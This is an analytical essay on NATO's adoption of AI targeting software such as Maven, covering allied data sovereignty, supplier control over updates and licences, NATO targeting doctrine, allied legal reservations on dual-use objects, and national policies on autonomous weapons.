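Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told an audience in Colorado that the allies share commercially produced intelligence through exceptions and workarounds. According to Defense News (2026), he wants new release rules, classification guides and contract frameworks, which he called "unglamorous work". *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an "incredibly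 high" compliance burden and finds little agreement among allies on what a "sovereign" cloud is, which delays purchases and makes it harder to connect systems. These sources don't quantify the delay, but they describe much the same problem from different angles.

Better labels would relieve some of it, since a gateway can read a label much faster than a release officer can read a report. The limits on where secret data may be stored are harder to relax. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* covers a talk by Dylan Brown of NCIA, who said that NATO allows commercial clouds to handle data up to Restricted but not Secret. He said about 80% of administrative and operational work happens at the Restricted level. Target proposals based on A's drone images would probably be in the remaining 20%, so the present policy speeds up office work before targeting.

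Wartime release rules have to be in place, and the files labelled, before a war starts. Some governments may assume that they can drop the restrictions once it does. Major General Rainer Beeck, one of NATO's senior cyberspace commanders, agreed that armed forces would then get the data. "The problem then is it's too late to organize," he said in The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*. He is surely right, because C cannot write, test and agree 32 sets of release rules in the first week of a war.

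### Who controls the updates

A country that fully controls its images may still depend on someone else for the software that interprets them. MSS NATO's openness to other companies' tools helps a little. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a headquarters that is unhappy with one classifier could plug in another while everyone keeps working from the same data. But this openness applies only to the connections between programs and does not let anyone inspect Palantir's own code.

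Governments need to check claims that software is open, even when another government supplies it. ECFR describes the Government Reference Architecture, nominally open-source American software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. The US Air Force manages and distributes the updates, and developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see the source code of substantial parts. A European air force that installed the software could not verify everything it does. Two manufacturers are a small sample, and both have a commercial interest, but a government can easily test their claim by asking for the code.

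ECFR proposes that all participating governments should see the code and that an independent multinational authority should certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of Linux. That would prevent a single state from controlling the updates. It might also be slow, as NATO committees are, and the intelligence services of all 32 governments would have to protect the code. A country that can't wait for such an authority can at least keep its own copy of each approved version, record its hash and run the same test images through it every morning. A change in the hash or the image labels without a signed order would show that someone else is controlling the updates.

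### The Starshield restrictions in Ukraine

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose contact with their operators when they flew faster than about 160 km/h. The drones were connected through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, which Ukraine used every day. Some links dropped at 72 km/h, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors, Defense Ministry in contact with US*, and nobody had warned the Ukrainian forces. Interceptor drones have to fly fast to catch Russian attack drones, so units had to cancel missions. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that President Trump declared the problem solved on 22 October and that Ukraine confirmed it two days later, when links held above 400 km/h again.

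Who ordered the limit is still in dispute. Musk wrote that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, reported for Reuters that officials traced the order to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown. Trump said that he hadn't ordered it and didn't think Musk had. Customers contract for Starshield through an office of the US Space Force, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026), which offers some support for Musk's claim of government control but doesn't establish who gave the order.

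Paying for a service did not give the buyer much control either. Poland pays for Ukraine's subscriptions to the civilian Starlink service, yet its foreign minister resorted to asking Musk on X whether he was playing politics with his products. A country in D's position might have to do the same. The log of an allied system should therefore record every restriction and the name of the person who ordered it, just as it records every target.

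### Does Maven have a kill switch?

European governments wondered whether someone could do the same to Maven. On 21 October, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters, "There are no kill switches." He said that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the software off remotely, and that customers had full operational control. The Vanguard USA (2026), which relays the interview, adds that customers decide whether Palantir employees help to run the system. Any who do are citizens of the customer's country and have its security clearance.

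Taken literally, the claim is plausible. Starshield depends on satellites that SpaceX operates, whereas Maven is software that can run on the customer's own computers. If the classified network for MSS NATO has no connection to Palantir, the company has no way to send a shutdown command. Mosley also said that many customers already run the software without Palantir's help. NATO could confirm all of this with an inspection, but it has not published the results of one.

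However, a supplier can make software useless without a switch by no longer sending updates. Maven would still run, but its security holes would stay open, and a classifier that nobody retrains would get worse as the enemy changed its camouflage. Updates could also introduce the kind of limit that Mosley says is absent. His assurance covers future versions only if NATO can inspect or refuse them.

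Relying on Palantir for support raises a similar issue. Palantir staff with the customer's nationality are less exposed to American pressure than Americans would be, but they still work for Palantir, which can reassign them. The licence might be a greater risk. If the software checks for a valid licence, it would stop working when the licence expires. If it doesn't check, NATO could keep using it after that date, possibly in breach of contract. The terms are not public, and neither NATO nor Palantir has disclosed the price.

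Export law is the weakest point in the assurance, because it can restrict what a customer does with equipment that works perfectly. Britain and France gave Ukraine European-built Storm Shadow cruise missiles (called SCALP in France). ECFR writes that Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data came under ITAR, the American arms export rules, so Washington had to approve. If similar rules cover a classifier, D might need American permission to act on its labels. NATO has not said publicly which export rules apply to MSS NATO.

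Such rules can also change overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off all users abroad until about 1 July. A headquarters that used one of these models over the internet would have lost access within hours. If the headquarters had run a copy on its own server, it could have kept working, although Anthropic might not have been allowed to help.

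Washington could also withhold data without disabling the software. It temporarily suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. Without American satellite images, Maven would still run but would have less to display.

Mosley's statement is therefore probably true, but it answers only a small part of the question. A drill would be the best way to answer the rest. The headquarters in C would work for two weeks without updates, calls to the company or a connection to any licence server, and for part of that time without American data. Staff would record everything that stopped working and how long it took to replace. NATO does not appear to have published the results of any such drill.

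### Germany, France and the European alternatives

Germany's objection to adopting Maven for its own forces is mainly about access to its data and has little to do with how well the system works. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's cyber command, said that giving industry personnel access to national German datasets was "out of the question". Mosley's promise of staff with the right passport does not meet this objection, because Palantir's German employees are still industry personnel. The German armed forces have also excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud.

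Yet Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some allies produce with Maven, according to Digital Today. Of the five kinds of control, Germany keeps those over its raw data, computers and staff, but it accepts results from a model it does not control. This is reasonable for logistics reports but riskier for target labels, because a German officer may have to act on a label from a system that Germany has decided not to give access to its own data.

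France, which has also declined Maven, has built its own command system, Arcadia, and its army has developed a language model for staff officers called Berthier (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* reports that President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed, in a joint declaration in the summer of 2026, to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" with Arcadia as its starting point. The French and German domestic intelligence services have chosen the French company ChapsVision over Palantir. Denmark had signed a seven-year deal that included Maven, but Euronews (2026) reports that it is now looking for local replacements.

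Not all Europeans are satisfied with buying European. Internal German notes show that officials worry Arcadia would merely replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Brussels has also refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. The German concern is reasonable, because a French supplier can also stop sending updates. Still, a German government has more ways to press a French company than an American one, and depending on two suppliers that are unlikely to fail at the same time is better than depending on one.

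The alternatives to Palantir may not be good enough. "As far as I know, today there is no real competitor for Palantir," Vandier told The Wald Brief in *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* His assessment is more credible because he is French and would presumably have been happy to name a French rival. He challenged European companies to offer something relevant within months or years, "and not a decade". In the meantime, he wants NATO to push suppliers towards systems that work together, so that dissatisfied countries can change supplier. Ukraine's own command system, Delta, is a partial exception to his assessment. ECFR considers it ahead of anything comparable in European armies because it connects sensors and weapons from every service and manufacturer. Delta shows that a country without America's budget can build such a system, although Ukraine did so in a war and for a single chain of command.

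The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who thinks that Europe would need about $3 trillion over ten years to end its dependence on American and Asian technology. That figure covers data centres, cloud services and model training for the whole economy, so it is of little use in estimating the price of a military classifier. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) calls for an entirely European AI ecosystem and argues that the allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. A country with less money could start with the parts whose loss would do the most harm. An American company representative at a NATO conference in November told AFP that armed forces need to be "sovereign enough". This seems a better target than complete independence, provided that each government writes down what "enough"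 means for each of the five kinds of control.

### When a supplier limits the use of its model

The United States has also had a dispute with a supplier. Claude, the Anthropic model that American forces reportedly used inside Maven against Iran, reached the Pentagon mainly through Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which clashed with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon then decided to phase Claude out of Maven. Palantir said other models could replace it, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a summary of BBC reporting.

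There is a strong argument for leaving such decisions to an elected government, but the developer may know better than the customer where a model is unreliable. A limit that the supplier discloses before the sale is also far less dangerous than one that the customer discovers during an operation. Both parties in this dispute knew what the limit was and who had set it, whereas Ukraine did not have that information about Starshield.

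An ally further down the chain may know less. If the headquarters in C uses a language model inside MSS NATO, the model's developer sets terms for Palantir, and Palantir sets terms for NATO, but D may have seen neither set. A change to the developer's terms could remove a function that D's planners rely on, without D taking part in the decision. Losing the language model would not normally stop a separate image classifier from labelling lorries, but it could remove the tool that summarises reports about them.

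Replacing the model is also more work than Palantir's answer suggests. A substitute may connect to the system in the same way and still make different mistakes, so the old model's tests and approvals do not apply to it. A should ask B's company and Palantir for a list of every outside model in the product and the limits on how each may be used. The contract should require several months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model or changes those limits, and should let A keep running the last approved version until it has tested the replacement.

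## Who approves a target in a NATO operation

In a NATO operation, the 32 member governments approve kinds of target, and military commanders approve individual targets. The country that owns the aircraft can then refuse to take part. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), or AJP-3.9, sets out this process as guidance for commanders and their staffs. It dates from November 2021, more than three years before NATO bought Maven, and does not mention AI. NATO does not appear to have issued a newer edition, although it has since updated the more general *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025).

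### What the North Atlantic Council approves

The Council approves the target sets NATO may act against, which are broad groups such as missiles, electric power, or ground forces and facilities. Before the Council decides, SACEUR proposes the sets and the Military Committee, made up of senior officers from the member countries, endorses them. The Council also approves the rules of engagement and the level of collateral damage (unintended casualties and destruction) that commanders may accept on their own authority.

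Approving a target set does not give permission to bomb everything in it. NATO's 24 examples of target sets include the general public and neutral media, because NATO also uses the word "target" for people it only wants to influence. Staff must make a legal assessment before any engagement.

Authority passes from the Council to SACEUR and then to the commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation. In the four-country example, this headquarters is in C. Below it, component commands direct the air, land, naval and special forces. Target engagement authority can move down the same chain, and NATO wants it at "the lowest practical level" for urgent targets. For air strikes in support of ground troops, a commander can delegate it to the controller who guides the aircraft.

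Each operation plan has a targeting annex, Annex II, which sets out who holds engagement authority, who validates targets, how staff must identify them and what they must archive. Anyone checking accountability should ask for this annex first. In the case of the farm lorry, the Council may have approved attacks on enemy missiles, but it had no part in deciding that the lorry carried any.

### From the candidate list to an order

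Suppose B's classifier finds a launcher next to the same barn every night for a week. The headquarters in C then has time for deliberate targeting, the fullest version of the process, which is meant for targets staff know about in advance.

Intelligence staff open an electronic folder and record the object's identification, location, function, significance and description. B's label may supply the identification and suggest the function. The staff then assess how losing the launcher would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. They also arrange quality control, an assessment of the intelligence's accuracy made at least one command level above the task force, in this case probably at SHAPE.

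The launcher now goes on the candidate target list, which contains objects that nobody has validated yet. A Target Validation Board decides what happens next. The task force commander chairs it, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. They consider the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and also whether the sources are accurate and credible. Durhin (2021), in conference slides on NATO's legal advisers, says that the lawyer gives advice but the commander is responsible for the decision.

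The launcher can end up on one of three lists:

- The joint target list contains validated targets. It does not authorise an attack on any of them.
- The restricted target list contains valid targets that NATO may attack only under certain conditions. An ally may be listening to the launcher's radio, for example, and want it left alone. The entry must specify the restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it.
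- The no-strike list contains objects that international law or NATO policy protects, such as a working hospital. The task force commander normally owns the list, but if the Council or SACEUR put an object on it, staff need approval from above to remove it.

An object's absence from the no-strike list does not make it a lawful target, and no list could include every farm lorry in a country. Under NATO doctrine, if staff doubt whether something normally used by civilians is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. But a confident label from the classifier may leave them with no doubt, and so no reason to apply the presumption.

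If the launcher is on the joint target list, a component command can nominate it for attack. The Joint Targeting Coordination Board ranks the nominations, and the task force commander approves the ranked list, called the joint prioritized target list. This is the most important approval in the process, because NATO defines this list as "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". The air component then puts the launcher in its daily orders and assigns D's aircraft to it.

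It may be difficult to establish afterwards who made each decision. The commander may delegate the chair of the validation board to "a staff branch" rather than to a specific person. The doctrine also gives the job of validating targets to the coordination board in one passage and to a working group in another. Annex II should settle who has the authority to validate targets, but only the minutes can show who used it. A high volume of targets would make decisions even harder to trace. At General Carpenter's 1,500 targets a day, a two-hour board meeting would allow less than five seconds for each, so the board would have to approve targets in batches or delegate the work.

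### When a target goes up to SACEUR or the Council

A sensitive target needs approval from NATO's strategic level, a national government, or both. The headquarters in C must also refer a target upwards if it lies outside the approved target sets or the expected collateral damage exceeds the commander's limit.

The case goes first to SHAPE's Strategic Targeting Board, which can send it back for more work. If the board is satisfied, a Target Clearance Board presents the target to SACEUR, who can approve it, reject it or refer it to the Council. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it. Countries may run their own reviews of targets they consider sensitive, and should warn NATO well in advance so the headquarters can allow time for them.

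This procedure is good at catching strikes that are politically awkward or likely to kill bystanders, but poor at catching wrong labels. A collateral damage estimate covers what is around the target, so if staff mistake the farm lorry for a launcher, they count the barn and the farmhouse but not the lorry or its driver. The estimate may then be so low that nobody above C sees the case.

### What each country still decides

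Countries that lend forces to NATO tell it in advance about their national caveats and any targets they must approve themselves. D also has an officer at SHAPE or the task force headquarters whom NATO calls the national approval authority. This officer has legal, policy and targeting advisers and can veto D's participation in a strike. Targets beyond the officer's authority go to D's capital for a decision.

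This officer is better known as the red card holder. The role developed over decades of allied air campaigns, in which one headquarters assigned targets to aircraft from many countries. A red card holder considers whether their country may strike the target, whether it wants to and whether it has a suitable weapon. But a red card only withdraws D's aircraft. The launcher stays on the list, and the headquarters can assign it to another country's crew.

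The 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* removed all references to the red card holder, according to its own list of changes. This does not affect D's veto. The 2016 edition already called the officer a "senior national representative" in its main chapters, though Durhin still used the older term about six weeks before the 2021 edition came out. She lists the role among the difficulties for "dual-hatted" legal advisers, who serve both NATO and their own country. An adviser may have to help a NATO commander with a strike while deciding whether to block it on D's behalf.

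The removal of vetting matters more. In the 2016 edition, NATO's intelligence staff vetted each proposed target to ensure that it "performs the specified function" for the adversary. For the lorry, this meant checking that it really was a launcher. The 2021 edition dropped vetting on the grounds that it is "a national responsibility", although one sentence still refers to "vetted target intelligence", probably by mistake.

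NATO still checks targets. Quality control covers much of the same ground as vetting and seeks agreement among intelligence specialists on what a target does, and validation still includes the credibility of the sources. But it is now easier for each country to assume that another has done the vetting. Officers in country C may think that country A vetted the label before sending it, while officers in A may think that they only passed on a sensor reading and that whoever proposes the target should vet it. The operation plan should therefore name the country that vets a target found by another country's sensor.

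A has less control over the strike than D. It can withdraw its drone or refuse to release the images, and its representative should have access to the target lists. But the doctrine's rules on national approval mainly cover countries whose forces carry out the attack, and they give A no clear veto over a strike by D once A has shared the label. B's government has a seat on the Council, but B's company has no role in the process.

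The host country, where NATO is operating, must consent to NATO's targeting activities on its territory. It may have a seat on the coordination board, and if it does not, the board must still consider its views. A partner country that hosts an operation should also list its critical infrastructure and the places NATO must not strike, and set a maximum casualty estimate for each attack. If the barn is in an ally's occupied border district, that ally can refuse the strike, but if it is in enemy territory, no host country has to consent. Read literally, the consent rule might also cover staff work at the headquarters in C, but C's government presumably doesn't approve each target that officers there propose.

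### Fewer checks when time is short

If a launcher appears too late for the day's plan, NATO uses dynamic targeting, in which staff redirect forces that are already available. The staff still have to complete any missing research and validation, but they may have minutes instead of days.

Time-sensitive targets are dangerous or valuable targets that NATO may soon lose the chance to hit. The Council approves the categories in advance, and a table called the time-sensitive target matrix specifies who may approve each type and how much collateral damage is acceptable. In NATO's sample matrix, the task force commander must approve an attack on a loaded Scud missile launcher, and the identification entry lists only input from intelligence and operations staff. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, any available asset should engage it immediately.

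Most of the decision has therefore been made before anyone finds a launcher, and the main task left is to classify the object as matching the entry or not. B's label "rocket launcher" is not enough, because it does not establish that the vehicle carries Scuds or is loaded. The commander may set stricter requirements, such as data from several sensors. But the doctrine also lets the commander accept more risk for some targets and attack "immediately upon detection", provided the attack complies with the law of war.

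AI could leave more time to check targets by finding them earlier. If it finds a launcher an hour earlier, though, a commander may prefer to strike sooner instead of spending the extra hour on checks.

Close combat falls outside the targeting process, although the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply. The doctrine also does not limit self-defence. Under their national laws, soldiers may use necessary and proportionate force against an actual or imminent attack. They may fire at something on the no-strike list if they respect the specific rules that protect it. No board meets in these cases, so if software labels an approaching drone as hostile, the crew may be the only people who can question the label.

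### Where an AI label enters the process

Member countries contribute to a NATO database of possible targets, much of which comes from an American database. NATO also prepares target folders in peacetime, so an object that A's software labelled years earlier could already have a folder when the Council approves an operation.

Software could also contribute to positive identification, the confirmation that NATO requires before an attack. NATO defines it as "recognition derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics" and does not specify that a person must do the recognising. If the same classifier supplied both the original label and the confirmation, the folder would appear to contain two pieces of evidence when it had only one. If the classifier also helped to assess the damage afterwards, it might count a burnt farm lorry as a destroyed launcher.

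The doctrine does not require anyone to record that a label came from a machine. Staff must keep the target folders and formal records of their decisions and any advice they received. The only reference to software versions is in a footnote about casualty estimates.

A folder that gave its source only as "imagery from A" would not obviously break any existing rule, yet an investigator could not tell from it whether an analyst had ever looked at the picture. The rules are arguably still enough, because a board can't judge whether a source is credible without knowing that it is a computer program, and a careful board would insist on being told. NATO may have stricter requirements in its internal targeting directive, ACO Directive 080-070, but it apparently hasn't published the current version.

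NATO could fix this without waiting for a new edition. Annex II already covers identification and archiving, so NATO could use it to require a record of the model's version, its score and the name of anyone who checked the image.

### The decisions behind the strike on the lorry

If the supposed launcher appears only once and the headquarters in C treats it as a time-sensitive target, the decisions would run roughly as follows.

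| Decision | Who takes it | What could prevent the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the target set, the time-sensitive category and the rules of engagement | The North Atlantic Council, on SACEUR's proposal | Little, since nobody has seen the lorry yet |
| Fly the drone and share what it finds | A's commander and release officer | A rule that an analyst must look at the image first |
| Label the lorry "rocket launcher" | Nobody, if the classification is autonomous | Better software or a human review |
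| Propose it as a time-sensitive target | The duty officer in C's time-sensitive target cell | Asking A for the image or for a second sensor |
| Validate it | The task force commander, or whoever has this authority under Annex II | Checking where the label came from |
| Approve the attack | The holder of engagement authority, who is the task force commander in NATO's sample | Refusing to approve without better identification |
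| Let D's aircraft take part | D's red card holder | A caveat that requires D to see the evidence |
| Release the weapon | D's crew | Seeing the irrigation pipes and cancelling the attack |

If the lorry is in a host country, that country also needs a chance to object. In an emergency, one commander might validate the target and approve the attack in the same conversation. The record should still list validation and approval as separate decisions, because an officer who is right that a Scud launcher is worth attacking can still mistake this lorry for one.

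### The same strike in a US-led coalition

The Council has no role in a US-led coalition, even if every member belongs to NATO. An American commander selects the targets under authority that comes from the president through the defense secretary. Each ally negotiates its own terms with Washington and applies its own rules of engagement to its aircraft. The red card matters more here than in a NATO operation because it may be D's only formal control over a particular strike. Errors can still happen, as in 2015, when the Dutch red card holder let the strike on Hawija in Iraq go ahead.

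Outsiders can have trouble telling which arrangement applies. In March 2011 a US-led coalition began the air campaign in Libya, and NATO took over before the end of the month with many of the same countries' aircraft. Because General Grynkewich holds both a NATO and an American command, the strike record should show whether he gave an order as SACEUR or as an American commander. If he gave it as an American commander, D can't assume that the Council approved the target set or the rules of engagement.

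## When allies disagree about targets and automation

NATO's targeting doctrine opens with three pages of reservations, in which member countries record the parts they reject or read differently. The 2021 edition includes reservations from Belgium, Germany and the United States, with a warning that the list may be incomplete. Officers at the headquarters in C may therefore follow different rules within the same approval process. If B's classifier marked an object as a "valid target", they could disagree about what the label meant even if the software had identified the object correctly. Their governments also disagree about how much of the decision the software may make.

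### What counts as a target

One of the United States' ten reservations concerns the word "target". NATO's definition includes people and groups that NATO only wants to influence. The narrower American definition covers an entity or object that "performs a function for the threat". A neutral radio station that NATO wants to win over would be a target under NATO's definition, but probably not under the American one.

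Germany objects for the opposite reason. It reads the 2021 edition as limiting targets to the adversary's side and keeps to the 2016 edition, which covered every kind of actor in the commander's plan. A database shared by all three would need a separate field for the intended effect. Without that field, software that matches targets with weapons might suggest firing a missile at the radio station.

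The United States also reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting operations, and directs its personnel to do so where that doctrine differs from NATO's. An American and a German at neighbouring desks in C could therefore apply different definitions while both obeying orders. They may also mean different things by "validated", since the United States rejects NATO's requirement that a gender adviser review targets before validation.

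Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. In another reservation, the United States says that nobody then has to distinguish them from military objectives. NATO's text is more cautious, and the alliance acknowledges in a footnote that member states interpret direct participation differently. If a civilian drives shells to a depot far behind the front, two allies might agree that the label "man unloading ammunition" is correct but disagree about whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting.

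Belgium mainly objects to a diagram that shows the law of armed conflict as a rectangle. In Belgium's view, the rectangle does not cover enough of self-defence, where the law still applies. This matters for automatic defences against drones, because a programmer who took the diagram literally might build a self-defence mode that skips the check for civilian aircraft.

The printed reservations leave out a larger dispute over whether an object may be a military objective because it helps to sustain a war, for example by funding it. American lawyers accept that it may, and on this basis US aircraft bombed Islamic State's oil lorries and cash stores. Many other governments think the link between selling oil and fighting is too remote, since almost any profitable business could otherwise become a target. A classifier's ability to recognise an oil lorry in a picture doesn't settle which view is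 right.

### The presumption in cases of doubt

Most allies take their definition of a military objective from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. An object may contribute to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and the military advantage must exist in the circumstances at the time. The article also established a presumption protecting normally civilian objects in cases of doubt, and it lists places of worship, homes and schools as examples.

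The article does not bind the United States or Türkiye, which have not joined the protocol. The United States has also entered a reservation rejecting the same presumption in NATO's doctrine. It denies that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains any such presumption for people or objects, and it argues that a presumption might demand more certainty than is realistic in combat. Commanders have to act on incomplete information, and an enemy can create doubt on purpose. Without a presumption, however, a commander who does not know what a building contains has no clear legal reason not to attack it.

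A separate American reservation cites the December 2016 version of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual as the source for the Pentagon's legal views. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless available information indicates they are military objectives. This removed much of the disagreement, although the reservation against the presumption remains in the 2021 doctrine. An ally that wants to know the American position should ask for the current manual, in case the Pentagon has changed it again.

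Allies that have joined the protocol also differ. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the similar presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander assesses the available information. It added that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops. France made a comparable declaration in 2001.

None of these rules specifies how much evidence is enough to overcome the presumption. Two legal advisers can therefore disagree about a building even though both can truthfully say they applied a presumption. If B's classifier labels the building "ammunition store" with a middling score, one adviser may treat the label as information that indicates a military objective, and the other may treat the score as proof of doubt.

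### One school under three countries' rules

Suppose A's drone films lorries unloading long crates at a village school at night. Children have lessons there during the day, and the school is on NATO's no-strike list. The classifier labels the building "ammunition store", and B's company has added a field that reads "valid target: yes". Officers from the United States, Germany and D look at the entry. D has joined the protocol, recorded no reservations and applies NATO's text exactly as printed.

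At first nobody knows what is in the crates. The German and D's officer must presume that the school is not contributing to military action, and they ask for more evidence. An American following the 2021 reservation would have no presumption to overcome. Under the 2023 manual, the American would also start from a presumption, but might decide that the crates and the label rebut it.

An intercepted telephone call then confirms that the school's gym is full of artillery shells. Lessons continue in the classrooms. The building is now a dual-use object, which means that it serves both civilian and military purposes, and the officers disagree in a different way:

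- The American considers the school a military objective. The US reservation holds that "objects are either military objectives or they are not", and that military use ends the protection. The children still count, because the expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and this may rule out the attack.
- The German also considers it a military objective, since Germany's reservation treats every dual-use facility as one by definition. But Germany recorded no objection to NATO's no-strike rule, under which a protected place must have stopped its original function before NATO attacks it. The German would presumably leave the school alone while lessons continue.
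- D's officer follows NATO's text, in which a dual-use object may or may not be a military objective. NATO's example is a hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients, and which therefore keeps its protected status. By the same reasoning, the school is still protected.

"Valid target: yes" is therefore right for the American, though the harm to the children must still be weighed. For the German it is legally right but misleading in practice, and for D's officer it is wrong. The answers may change again if the summer holidays start the next morning, even though the drone's picture of the gym stays the same.

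The American objection to NATO's rule is serious because, under the rule, an enemy could protect a stock of shells by keeping a class running next door. NATO can defend the rule as a policy, since its targeting guidance may be stricter than the law, but the rule is harder to defend as a description of the law. Germany is right that NATO's note on dual-use objects is confused, because the note discusses whether something with no military purpose or use could be a military objective. But Germany's definition is slightly too broad. Article 52 also requires a definite military advantage, and destroying a bridge that the enemy army used last month may no longer offer one.

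### How much each country leaves to the machine

American policy is the most detailed and the most likely to change soon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, and that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not ban the weapons. The White House wants the Pentagon to review the forthcoming version every year, so an American limit programmed into an allied system could be out of date within months.

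The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine goes further. According to NDTV, its new chapter on AI states that faster wars and the enemy's own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. The chapter is about the future, and a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Congress could limit the policy change. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft law would make the directive's phrase about human judgment a legal requirement.

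Germany and France have both rejected fully autonomous weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement opposed lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban. That coalition left office in 2025, so the agreement no longer binds the government. In 2022, Germany, France and five other European countries proposed a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and rules for other autonomous weapons. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee accepted "partially autonomous" lethal weapons, provided humans remain in command of them.

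British policy, published in 2022, requires human involvement that suits the context whenever forces identify, select and attack targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that some British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries are having similar debates. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary. According to the Greek news site in.gr, he also insisted that this was consistent with existing policy. He may be right, because the policy's reference to context can be read broadly.

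Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new British government has since "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. If that criticism is fair, Britain would struggle to tell whether a looser rule led to more mistaken strikes.

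These positions differ less than the politicians' language suggests. Germany and France object to weapons that are entirely outside human control, and the American directive also requires commanders to exercise judgment. All four governments could accept the strike in the four-country example, because an officer orders it. They might disagree about whether that officer must see the image, or whether a person must approve each shot at a swarm of drones, but their broad policy statements don't cover such questions.

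Governments may also reach different decisions even when their lawyers agree. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser in British targeting considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether Britain should carry it out. For example, a lawful strike might wreck secret ceasefire talks or divide the coalition. The article urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay with humans.

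### The UN decision of November 2026

International rules will not settle these differences soon. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately, which 163 states had urged in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

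NATO members disagreed at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Belgium and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under a 1980 convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

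Even a strong treaty might not cover B's classifier, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets, and the classifier only labels objects. The experts could include such software, but A and D can't rely on that and won't know until 2028, so they need their own agreement in the meantime.

### Whose limit should apply?

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers what happens when allies share a system that acts too fast for a person to review each action properly. One ally requires a human to approve every attack. Another lets the machine attack within an area a commander has pre-approved, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence. Oktenli asks whose threshold governs and who is accountable when the thresholds conflict. He worries that a cautious country may discover afterwards that it took part in a strike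 its own rules forbid.

He proposes that each country declare its limits in machine-readable form before joining the system. The system would apply the strictest limit by default and log which one it used. The allies would also rehearse disagreements in their exercises.

Oktenli says this is not yet a crisis. His evidence shows that governments use different language, but not that two of them have set conflicting limits for a particular system. The risk is still real, even in slower systems. If A's software passes on unreviewed labels and D requires an analyst to have seen the image, their rules conflict even if D's officer has an hour to decide.

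Programming a system to follow the strictest ally's rules is difficult when each ally is stricter on different points. Suppose country A requires an analyst to look at every image but accepts a single sensor, while country D accepts unreviewed images but requires two kinds of sensor and forbids attacks within 500 metres of a school. To satisfy both, the system has to apply all three conditions. In general, if *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *Pₙ* are the sets of attacks that each of *n* countries permits, the system may carry out only those in *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*, the attacks that every country permits.

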